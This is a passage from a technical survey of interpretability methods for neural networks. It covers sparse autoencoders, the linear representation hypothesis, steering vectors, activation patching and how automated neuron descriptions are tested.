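The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most entries of f to zero. The coefficient λ sets the balance between them. The columns need a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty just by making the columns longer and the entries of f smaller.

The example with three concepts shows why the penalty helps. With a dictionary of directions along the neuron axes, rebuilding B = (−0.5, 0.87) takes 0.5 of one direction and 0.87 of another, a total of 1.37. With B in the dictionary, the total is 1. The same holds for C, so the penalty favours A, B and C over the neuron axes.

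But the penalty can also favour directions that combine concepts. An input with both A and B has the activation vector (0.5, 0.87). The penalty is 2 if the autoencoder represents this vector as a sum of A and B, but only 1 if the dictionary contains a direction that matches it. If A and B often occur together, the autoencoder may learn a separate feature for the combination. Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred features in one dictionary that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. They acknowledge that the penalty may be responsible, but suspect that the model itself partly uses such separate features, since one for "the" in physics allows more precise predictions of the next word.

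| Method | Where the direction comes from | Labels needed before? | Examples needed afterwards to name it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Two average activation vectors | Yes | No, only to check it |
| Linear probe | Weights of a classifier | Yes | No, only to check it |
| Concept activation vector | Weights of a classifier that separates a concept from random inputs | Only examples of the concept | No, only to check it |
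| Sparse autoencoder | A column of the learned dictionary | No | Yes |

An autoencoder produces thousands of numbered but unnamed directions. Researchers describe them by collecting activating examples, as they do for neurons, so the same problems with examples can arise. Testing the descriptions can even become harder. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) notes that overly broad descriptions, like "the word stop" in the earlier example, become a more serious problem as features get sparser and more specific.

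### Features against neurons in a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues directly compared an autoencoder's features with the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer language model. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion of the model's activation vectors and used a dictionary of 4,096 features for the comparison, excluding the 460 that were never or almost never active. The activations were taken just after the ReLU, so the neurons were hidden units, unlike the output coordinates in the BERT study.

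One author rated features and neurons without knowing which was which. He scored each out of 14 points: up to 3 for his confidence in a description, 5 for how well it fitted the strongly activating tokens, 3 for how well it fitted the tokens that the feature or neuron makes more likely, and 3 for how specific it was. To avoid relying on top examples, the researchers divided each activation range into 11 equal intervals, which he scored separately. He scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons, which means he could not form any hypothesis about a typical neuron.

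Automated tests also found features clearer than neurons. The language model Claude described each feature or neuron from examples of all activation strengths, then used the description to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for features. Claude also used the descriptions to judge which tokens each feature or neuron makes more likely. It was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

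Features matched their descriptions less consistently at low activations, as is often true of neurons. One feature responds to Arabic script, which accounts for 0.13 per cent of the model's training tokens but 81 per cent of those that activate the feature. The Arabic share rises from 25 per cent where the feature is barely active to 98 per cent where it is strongly active. No neuron is equivalent to this feature. The most similar one responds to a mixture of non-English languages, which are easy to combine in superposition because they rarely occur together.

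These results show convincingly that an autoencoder can find clearer units than this model's neurons, but they are weaker evidence about neurons in general. The model was tiny, there was only one rater, and the autoencoder had eight times as many features as the layer had neurons, so each feature could be narrower. The rating scale also gave points for being specific. The features also did not account for everything the layer does. When the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model lost 21 per cent of the benefit it normally gets from the layer.

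### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Researchers later applied autoencoders to much larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, and automated scores became a standard measure of success. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a high score shows that an autoencoder has found something the model learned.

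They trained autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models and of copies with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training, and others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. One version kept the trained vectors that represent the input tokens. As a control, they also ran the trained model after replacing each token's vector with new random numbers every time the token appeared.

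For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 features from examples. It was then given texts with certain tokens marked and used the description to judge whether those were the tokens that activate the feature. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control was close to chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower.

A random network can produce features that are easy to describe because it treats the same token much the same way each time. If the input is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This is the same sparse sum with different directions, and an autoencoder can recover it. Heap and colleagues show in toy examples that random nonlinear layers can also preserve this structure, and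 perhaps strengthen it, but they leave open which effect explains their results. So a description such as "the token 'file'" may be accurate, but it describes the text rather than anything the network learned to compute.

The average score does not reflect a difference between the trained and random networks. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. In the random models, features in all layers mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

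Bricken and colleagues had already seen a version of the problem when they shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and trained another autoencoder on it. The median score for predicting activations was higher for the shuffled model than for the trained one, because so many of the shuffled model's features responded to a single token. Heap and colleagues cite this experiment as one in which automated scores distinguished the two models, but the medians support this only for the test of which tokens a feature makes more likely, where the shuffled model scored at chance.

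The result undermines a high average score as evidence that an autoencoder has found concepts the model learned. It also suggests that features may outscore neurons in automated tests partly because some features are narrow and easy to describe. It doesn't show that features of trained models are meaningless, and Heap and colleagues say they do not claim this. It also doesn't affect evidence about what features do. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic feature, the model got worse at predicting Arabic script, which a network with random weights can't do in the first place.

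### Later tests of sparse autoencoders

Another way to test the scores is to keep the trained model and make parts of the autoencoder random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, mainly with the small language model Gemma-2-2B. In their mildest version, each direction in the dictionary had to stay close to its random starting point. These autoencoders scored slightly lower than fully trained ones on automated descriptions (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting labelled concepts with a single feature (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly higher on editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72).

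However, "close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, so a direction could still have a learned component of 0.6. That is a lot in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. With fixed random directions, the score for editing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, so learning the directions helps. Most surprisingly, when autoencoders learned the dictionary but measured the activations along fixed random directions, about 30 per cent of their features still had description scores above 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5.

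Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as seems realistic, all four types of autoencoder explained 71 per cent of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, almost all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong directions. The researchers present this as a criticism of how the field evaluates autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves.

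The practical benefits have been smaller than early work suggested. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared probes that use an autoencoder's features with strong ordinary probes on many datasets and found that the advantages reported earlier were illusory. Comparisons between scores also need care, because *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that most of the variation in scores comes from procedural choices, such as which text collection is used, which examples are sampled and which model writes the descriptions.

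A more informative test is whether the same feature reappears when training is repeated. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same activations from GPT-2, changing only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run's autoencoder had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. Removing stable features damaged the model's predictions far more than removing unstable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their lower activity. When they used a GPT-2 with random weights instead, the share of stable features fell sharply, although automated descriptions of its features could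 still score highly.

Together, the unstable features covered much the same part of activation space in every run, so they were not just noise, but each autoencoder divided that part up differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 true directions lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the plane but not the individual directions. In such a region, a direction can have consistent examples and a good description even though another training run would have produced a different direction.

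## When does a direction fail to stand for a concept?

Every method for finding meaningful directions assumes that the network represents a concept as a direction, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. Many successful probes depend on it, but experiments up to November 2026 have shown several ways it can fail.

### What the hypothesis claims

Elhage and colleagues stated the hypothesis in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If concepts 1, 2 and so on are present with strengths x_1, x_2, …, the activation vector is

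h = x_1·v_1 + x_2·v_2 + …

where v_i is the direction for concept i. Olah, a co-author, later decided that this definition had run two claims together. One is that each concept takes up a single dimension. The other is that concepts behave linearly in the mathematical sense, which Olah spelled out as two properties in a July note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024):

- **Composition as addition.** When two concepts occur together, their vectors add up. The vector for feedback in an informal style is the vector for feedback plus the vector for informal writing.
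- **Intensity as scaling.** The length of a concept's vector expresses how strongly the concept is present, or how confident the model is. If a text is probably about Monday but leaves some doubt, the Monday vector should be shorter.

Olah cares much more about these two properties than about the number of dimensions. Researchers could adapt most interpretability work to concepts with several dimensions, but if the two properties didn't hold, they would have to reconsider even how to think about weights.

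*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis, following an essay by Smith. The weak version holds that some concepts are linear, and the strong version holds that all of them are. A single exception refutes the strong version. The weak version is hard to doubt, but a researcher can't use it to determine whether a particular concept is linear, which seems to vary from case to case. Researchers often use a difference of means as a steering vector, which they add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering works better when the differences between individual examples with and without the behaviour point in similar directions, and concluded that steering is unreliable for behaviours without a coherent direction.

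### Days of the week on a circle

Some concepts seem to need more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a feature irreducibly two-dimensional if no choice of axes splits it into two parts that vary independently or two parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude vary independently, so they count as two one-dimensional features. Separate directions for two breeds of dog that never occur together also count as two features. Points spread around a circle are irreducibly two-dimensional because, on any axes, knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two values.

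Engels and colleagues searched for such features by grouping the directions of a sparse autoencoder according to their cosine similarity. The sparsity penalty discourages the autoencoder from combining two directions to rebuild a point, so it tends to cover a circle with many neighbouring directions, which end up in the same group. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, they found one in which the days of the week lie on a circle in calendar order, and others with similar circles for months and for the years of the twentieth century.

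Engels and colleagues then tested whether models compute with the circles, using prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday prompts correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29, and both did better on months. They fitted a linear map from the activations to the circle, with day k at the point (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)). They then moved the activation to a different day's point and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered 8 of the 49 prompts correctly, about as many as guessing would get right, so finding a circle doesn't show that the model does arithmetic with it.

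A circle sounds like a counterexample to linearity, but a linear probe can still read it. Two dot products recover the two coordinates, and for any single day one is enough. The scores on Monday's direction are the cosines of the angles between the days:

| Monday | Tuesday, Sunday | Wednesday, Saturday | Thursday, Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |

A later neuron that subtracts 0.7 and applies ReLU is active only for Monday. Olah describes a feature of this kind as a collection of rays from the origin, where the choice of ray determines the meaning and the distance along it determines the intensity.

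Adding vectors within the circle can give the wrong day. The vectors for Monday and Wednesday sum to a vector of length 1.25 that points exactly at Tuesday, so a model that was unsure between Monday and Wednesday and simply added the two would appear confident about Tuesday.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested how a model represents such uncertainty. They gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied how strongly the wording favoured one day. The activations mostly stayed near one of the two days instead of moving through the space between them. As the wording became more even, the activations' average distance from the centre shrank by 21 to 27 per cent, much as in Olah's example of the uncertain Monday.

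The same study also provides evidence that composition works by addition. Gupta and colleagues took excerpts of web text that end in the name of a day and swapped in each of the other six. Activations for the same day had a typical spread between excerpts of 0.65 times the circle's radius. After they subtracted each excerpt's average over the seven versions, the spread fell to 0.23 times the radius. So the text before the day in each excerpt mostly adds the same vector whichever day follows.

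Gupta and colleagues dispute that the circle is continuous. Olah had suggested that if a model placed midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, this would be a reason to treat the days as one multi-dimensional feature instead of several one-dimensional ones. Engels and colleagues reported a similar effect, in which "very early" and "very late" shifted a day towards its neighbours. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shifts but found that they were at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted train time by less than 0.02 hours, while a step of the same length outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

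Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation around the circle in equal steps at layer 2. The model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Part of this pattern came from the model's scores for the day names, but a weaker version remained without them. The days therefore look like seven rays that happen to lie in a plane, which leaves less for the extra dimension to explain. Colours and other continuous concepts may behave differently, but they leave these to future work.

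### Linear only within a region

Under Olah's second property, lengthening a vector should give more of the same. In a network with ReLU, this can hold only up to a point. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that each ReLU neuron divides its input space with a flat boundary and is active on only one side. Together, the neurons in the later layers divide the activation space into a huge number of flat-sided regions called polytopes. Within one polytope the same neurons are active everywhere, so the rest of the network amounts to a single matrix and a constant, but the matrix changes from one polytope to the next.

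Suppose we add c times a direction v to an activation vector h. A neuron in the next layer with input weights w and bias b then computes

ReLU(⟨w, h⟩ + c·⟨w, v⟩ + b)

and it switches on or off at c = −(⟨w, h⟩ + b)/⟨w, v⟩. The switching point depends on h, so the same length of v can be on different sides of it for different inputs.

Suppose one neuron computes ReLU(c) and another computes ReLU(c − 2). Behaviour X depends on the first neuron's activation minus twice the second's, and behaviour Y depends only on the second's.

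| Length c | First neuron | Second neuron | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The direction looks like a perfectly linear representation of X up to length 2, but at length 4 it produces only Y. Additional neurons with other thresholds could add other behaviours at other lengths.

Black and colleagues saw a mild case of this failure in an image classifier. When they scaled up one layer's hidden activations for a picture of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah, although the direction of those activations had not changed. They conclude that a direction needs a "distribution of validity", a range within which it has its usual meaning, and point out that the linear view doesn't specify this range.

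Polytopes describe a ReLU network exactly, but there are far too many to study one by one. Black and colleagues expect neighbouring polytopes to have similar matrices, which would explain why directions are useful despite the boundaries. They accept that some directions have a clear meaning and don't propose to give up on directions. Current language models use smooth activation functions, so the boundaries between polytopes are gradual, but the argument still applies.

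### One vector, four behaviours

In November 2026, Hewitt looked for the worst way that scaling a steering vector can fail in a language model. The first experiment used gradient descent to find a single vector that works for four different tasks, one of which was to make the model's responses negative in tone. When Hewitt added the vector to the activations at one length, it steered the model towards the first task alone. At three other lengths, it steered the model towards the other three tasks, one at each length. If lengthening the vector simply intensified its effect, a longer vector would have produced a stronger version of the first behaviour.

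In the second experiment, Hewitt found two vectors that each steered well for its own task, but whose sum steered for an unrelated third task. If concepts composed by addition, the sum should have produced both of the original behaviours.

Hewitt found the vectors by gradient descent, making example responses for each task more likely. A KL penalty, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another, discouraged unnecessary changes. Hewitt sees no reason to call these vectors less natural than a difference of means or an autoencoder feature, which one might argue is why they shouldn't be expected to stand for concepts. The mean of many activations in a high-dimensional space is also an odd object, and vectors from gradient descent steer better while keeping the quality of the text. Hewitt allows that a precise definition of "natural" may exist that excludes these counterexamples,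 but leaves it to those who think the distinction matters to provide one.

Hewitt agrees with defenders of linearity that the experiments leave the weak version standing, since some directions could be linear even if these are not. The claim Hewitt refutes also differs from Olah's. Olah's hypothesis is that when a concept is present, the model represents it by a vector in a certain direction. This doesn't imply that every direction belongs to a concept, or that a direction means the same thing at every length. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for many strange vectors, and the search selected for them. Gupta and colleagues instead recorded activations from the model's own processing of text, where both properties held fairly well.

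The lengths may also matter. According to *a geometric account of activation steering through angle*, several recent works argue that adding a vector can change the length of the activations so much that the model no longer works normally. Some researchers therefore rotate the activation towards a concept's direction and keep its length fixed. If the model's own activations never reach some of Hewitt's four lengths along the vector, the defender can say those lengths fall outside the range where linearity was supposed to hold.

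These replies defend the theory better than they defend the way researchers often use it, which is to judge a direction by whether it steers. Hewitt's vectors pass that test. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla also found little connection between steering for a concept and representing it. Shukla broke down steering vectors for 950 concepts into sparse autoencoder features, using four steering methods and five layers of a small Gemma model. If the vectors encoded their concepts, the matching features should have been prominent, but they appeared among the top 20 at most 0.4 per cent of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. The autoencoder could be to blame, since many of its features don't reappear when training is repeated. Still, successful steering is poor evidence that a vector is the model's own representation of a concept.

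### Waking a dormant pathway

A steering vector has to change the output, but nothing requires ordinary inputs to vary along it. Researchers who want to know what a model itself uses therefore often prefer activation patching, which takes the size of the change from a real input. To patch along a direction v, they run the model on inputs A and B, and give B's activation the projection score that A's has:

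h_patched = h_B + (⟨h_A, v⟩ − ⟨h_B, v⟩)·v

If the model now answers as it would for A, v seems to carry the information that distinguishes the two. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this conclusion can be wrong. The patch needs v to do two things, namely differ between the inputs and affect the output, and v can get these from two unrelated directions:

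v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant)/√2

The activations for inputs A and B differ along v_disconnected, but the activations along this direction don't affect any later part of the network. Changing the activations along v_dormant would affect the output, but they are the same for both inputs.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) works through an example of this in a tiny network with three hidden neurons that copies its input, x. The hidden activations are (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times neuron 1, plus 2 times neuron 2, plus 1 times neuron 3. Neuron 1 is disconnected, neuron 2 is dormant, and the signal passes through neuron 3. Suppose we run the network on the input 1 and patch in activations from the input 5.

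| Patch along | Patched activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching the mixture of the first two neurons has the full effect, although patching either one alone has none. Neuron 1 makes the mixture's score differ between the inputs, and patching in that difference raises neuron 2 from 0 to 2, a value it never has in normal operation.

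The hidden layer of a transformer's MLP is a likely place for such mixtures. It is typically four times as wide as the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have no effect on what the MLP writes to the stream. Makelov and colleagues looked for an example in GPT-2. They gave it unfinished sentences, such as one in which Mary and John go shopping and John then hands some milk to someone. The model should fill in "Mary", the name mentioned only once. They used gradient descent to find a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode which name came first, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They expect the same in any MLP layer that lies between two parts of the network that pass information through the residual stream. The effect might also explain why researchers can sometimes edit a fact by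 changing weights in a layer where the model doesn't appear to store it.

To detect such a direction, Makelov and colleagues remove the part of v that the output weights map to zero and patch along the rest. If most of the effect disappears, they count the direction as illusory. Wu and colleagues object that this test can reject good directions. In the small network, the part of neuron 3's direction that remains is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it raises the output only from 1 to 1.8. The test would therefore count neuron 3 as illusory, although it is the one neuron that carries the signal. The same calculation for (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives 2.6, so the test would rank the misleading direction higher.

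However, this objection depends on whether the remaining vector is rescaled to length one, as it is in the original code. Wu and colleagues note this step and expect it to make matters worse, but in their example it does the opposite. The remaining vector points the same way for both directions, so after rescaling the output is 5 in either case. The test can't distinguish the two directions in a network with one output number, so such a network is a poor guide to how the test performs on an MLP layer, whose output has hundreds of dimensions.

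Their more general point doesn't depend on the arithmetic. Inputs change activations in many ways that have no effect on later layers, so almost any direction, including that of a single neuron, will have a part with no effect. Wu and colleagues regard this as an ordinary fact about the geometry of networks and reject the word "illusion". The mixture is also hard to dismiss on the ground that its patched activations are unnatural. No input to the small network produces (3, 2, 1), but none produces (1, 0, 5) either. Neuron 3 differs from the mixture because it passes on the signal when nobody intervenes, which the result of a patch doesn't show.

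Wu and colleagues also doubt that the effect has misled anyone in practice. For the MLP directions in the GPT-2 experiment, patching produced the predicted answer in at most 4.2 per cent of cases, while GPT-2 itself answers 91.6 per cent of these sentences correctly. Wu and colleagues had seen figures around 85 per cent in their own work on another model, so they consider 4 per cent a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had measured how far a patch shifts the gap between the model's scores for the two names, and that gap can change a lot without changing the answer. The GPT-2 results are therefore better evidence that dormant pathways exist than that a direction with a strong effect is likely to rely on one.

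The two groups agree that patching along directions can work. Makelov and colleagues found another direction for the order of the names in the residual stream, where they argue the problem is less common. To support it, they relied on the effect of the patch, on earlier research that had traced which parts of GPT-2 handle the order of the names, and on further experiments that confirmed the direction played the expected role there.

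## How is a description tested?

Patching shows whether a direction can affect the output, but most descriptions are about inputs. For example, "this neuron responds to days of the week" is a claim about which tokens activate the neuron. Readers usually also take it to mean that the network uses the neuron to process days of the week. Either claim can be true without the other, so they need different tests.

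*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) expresses the two claims as two functions. The first maps the input to the activation, and a description of it should specify which inputs produce high activations. The second maps the activation to the network's output, and a description of it should specify how changing the activation affects the output. Prediction tests address the first function and intervention tests address the second.

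| Test | Procedure | Result that supports the description |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A language model reads the description and predicts the activation at every token of a text | The predictions correlate with the true activations |
| Detection | A language model reads the description and picks out the new passages that should activate the neuron | It picks the right passages |
| Generated inputs | A model produces texts or images that fit the description | They activate the neuron more than ordinary inputs do |
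| Ablation | Researchers set the activation to zero or to its average | The network gets worse at what the description covers, and at little else |
| Swapping | Researchers copy the activation from one input into a run on another | The output changes to match the first input |
| Steering | Researchers raise the activation while the model writes | The text shifts as the description predicts |

The first three are prediction tests and the last three are intervention tests. All six also work for a direction, with the projection score in place of the activation.

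### Detection on new text

Simulation, the method OpenAI used for GPT-2 XL, is expensive because the simulator must predict a number for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) proposed cheaper tests that need only yes-or-no answers. In detection, the scoring model judges whether the description fits a whole passage. In fuzzing, which Heap and colleagues used on random networks, it judges whether the description fits marked tokens. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model costs $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing and at least $3,600 by simulation.

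Detection and fuzzing reveal different mistakes. If a feature is active on "stop" only after "don't", the description "the word stop" can do well at fuzzing, because the marked word in every activating passage is "stop". It will do worse at detection if the other passages include phrases like "bus stop". Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both. They also had people rate 81 descriptions, and the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection.

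One weakness of fuzzing, which these averages don't show, is that its scores depend heavily on a description's wording and not just its meaning. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measured how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features when the descriptions were merely reworded. The share was at least 82 per cent for simulation and detection, but only about 25 per cent for fuzzing.

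### An audit of 300 confident descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues audited the best of OpenAI's descriptions. They counted about 1,700 neurons with a score of at least 0.8 (Atkinson and Feucht put the number at just over 1,000) and drew 300 of them at random. They then tested each description in two ways:

1. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and wrote a sentence around each. The neuron should activate on all of them.
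2. The researchers searched a large collection of text for tokens that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each one fitted the description. All of them should fit.

The first set gives the precision, which is the share of fitting texts that activate the neuron. The second gives the recall, the share of activating texts that fit. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

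On average, precision was 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. The neurons failed to activate on about a third of the texts that should have activated them, and half of the texts that did activate them were unrelated to the description. The descriptions still did far better than the same descriptions paired with random neurons, which had an F1 of zero.

F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with OpenAI's original score. All 300 of OpenAI's scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation within such a narrow range would be weak even if the scores were useful overall. The result shows that the original score can't pick out the best of the high-scoring descriptions, but not whether a description that scores 0.8 is better than one that scores 0.2.

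The audit was also strict, because it counted any activation above zero. Some of the low recall may come from weak activations, which several researchers consider meaningless. But weak activations can't explain one error that Huang and colleagues examined closely. OpenAI described a neuron as representing "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", but the neuron was about as active on "major", "enormous" and "profound" as on their opposites. In a sample of 100 faulty descriptions, at least six had this problem with antonyms. Another neuron, supposedly for days of the week, also activated for "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and tended to activate for days only when they followed "on". Most of the errors, however, involved a separate, coherent concept that the description left out, as expected of polysemantic neurons.

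The researchers also tested whether a group of neurons fits a description better than a single neuron does. For each description, they took the neurons in the layer whose descriptions were most similar to it and trained a linear probe on them, finding a direction that uses only those neurons. They compared these probes with ones trained on random neurons from a layer.

| Neurons in the probe | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
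|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 with similarly described neurons | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| F1 with random neurons | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.69 |

Combining neurons helps, but the lead over random neurons shrinks from 0.31 to 0.04. A single random neuron's score rises from 0 to 0.29 once the probe can choose the threshold and sign. With 16 neurons, a probe can apparently find the concept almost anywhere in the layer. This fits the view that networks spread concepts over many neurons, but it also means that a probe's success is little evidence about the particular neurons it uses.

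### Why ten texts rarely reveal a mistake

Huang and colleagues use an example to show how a wrong description can have perfect recall. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Recall is 1 because everything that activates the neuron fits the description, but precision is 0.5 because half of what fits the description does not activate the neuron.

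OpenAI computed its score from ten texts, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. The top five all contain "2000", and the simulator gets them right. If none of them also mentions 2001, the mistake can affect the score only when "2001" turns up in one of the five random texts. If a share p of all texts contains it, the probability of this is

1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If 0.1 per cent of random texts contain "2001", the test has about a 0.5 per cent chance of including one, so the wrong description gets a perfect score 99.5 per cent of the time. A 95 per cent chance of including at least one would require about 3,000 random texts. Twenty sentences written from the description would include about ten.

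Small samples also make feature rankings unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, the features with the highest simulation scores on one sample of activating examples were no more likely than chance to have the highest scores on another.

### Measures that overlook a bad description

Drawing more texts helps only if the mistake affects the score. Suppose that out of 100,000 texts, 100 contain "2000" and another 100 contain "2001", and that activations are either 0 or 1. The table compares the description above, which is too broad, with one that is too narrow because it mentions only 2000 when the neuron activates on both years. A perfect description would score 1 on every line.

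| Measure | Description too broad | Description too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 0.5 | 1 |
| Accuracy (share of texts on which neuron and description agree) | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Balanced accuracy (average of the accuracy on activating and on other texts) | 0.9995 | 0.75 |
| Average activation on fitting texts minus average on the rest | 0.5 | 0.999 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
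| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Accuracy doesn't reveal either mistake, because in nearly all of the texts the neuron is inactive and the description doesn't apply. Several other measures reveal only one of the two. Only F1 and correlation fall clearly in both cases.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two sanity checks. Both start with the right concept for a unit and label every input by whether the concept is present. The missing labels test deletes half of the positive labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until the number of positive labels has doubled. A measure passes if its score drops noticeably for more than 90 per cent of units in each test. This must hold both for real units from vision and language models and for simulated units that match a concept perfectly.

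Of 18 measures, only five passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision and the difference in average activation failed the missing labels test, recall and balanced accuracy failed the extra labels test, and accuracy failed both. Measures nearly always failed because the neurons were rarely active. When simulated neurons were active on more than 10 per cent of inputs, every measure except recall detected the extra labels. But real neurons are often active on far fewer inputs, and sparse autoencoders are designed to make their features rare.

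Of the methods described earlier, Network Dissection used IoU, which passes the checks. Asking people whether a description fits a neuron's top pictures measures only recall, so "animals" would get a perfect score for a neuron that responds only to pets. Correlation passes on a random sample of inputs, but not on OpenAI's mixture of top and random texts. With a mixture of this kind, it detected the extra labels for 60 per cent of real units, compared with 99.9 per cent on a random sample. Oikarinen and colleagues note that researchers could still oversample strong activations to save money if they corrected for it in the calculation. They also stress that passing the checks is only a minimum requirement for a good measure.

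### Test items that give away the answer

A sound measure can still mislead if a scorer could get the answers right without the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for such clues in public test data. One set consisted of 1,001 fuzzing runs on 500 autoencoder features from GPT-2 small, stored on Neuronpedia. Language models that read the descriptions had a balanced accuracy of 0.838. A rule that only counted the marked tokens reached 0.969, because the software had put an average of 3.6 marks in the passages that didn't activate the feature and 1.9 in those that did. (The site doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software.)

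The counting rule required the number of marks in the non-activating passages. A version without this number still scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. OpenAI's neuron data contains a simpler clue, because each file lists the five strongest texts first. For 400 neurons, a rule based on this order had an average correlation of 0.227 with the true activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations, which used the descriptions.

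None of this proves that the language models exploited the clues, and Chen found no evidence that published rankings of features are wrong. But a score of 0.84 means little if a rule that ignores the description scores higher. Chen recommends reporting both scores, as well as the score for a different feature's description. On passages cut at random places, so that position gave no clue, one scorer had an average correlation of 0.331 when given the right descriptions and 0.013 when given shuffled ones. So descriptions contain information about activations, though less than the headline scores suggest.

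### Generating inputs from a description

Researchers can avoid the shortage of rare examples by making their own. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, do this for neurons in image networks:

1. A text-to-image model produces pictures from the description.
2. The network processes these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs, and the researchers record the neuron's average activation on each.
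3. They compare every generated picture with every control photograph. The score, called the AUC, is the share of pairs in which the generated picture activates the neuron more.

A useless description scores about 0.5, as in the PRISM experiment on text. If two generated pictures have activations of 5 and 3 and two photographs have activations of 4 and 1, the generated picture has the higher activation in three of the four pairs, so the score is 0.75. A second score subtracts the photographs' average activation from the generated pictures' average, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the photographs' activations.

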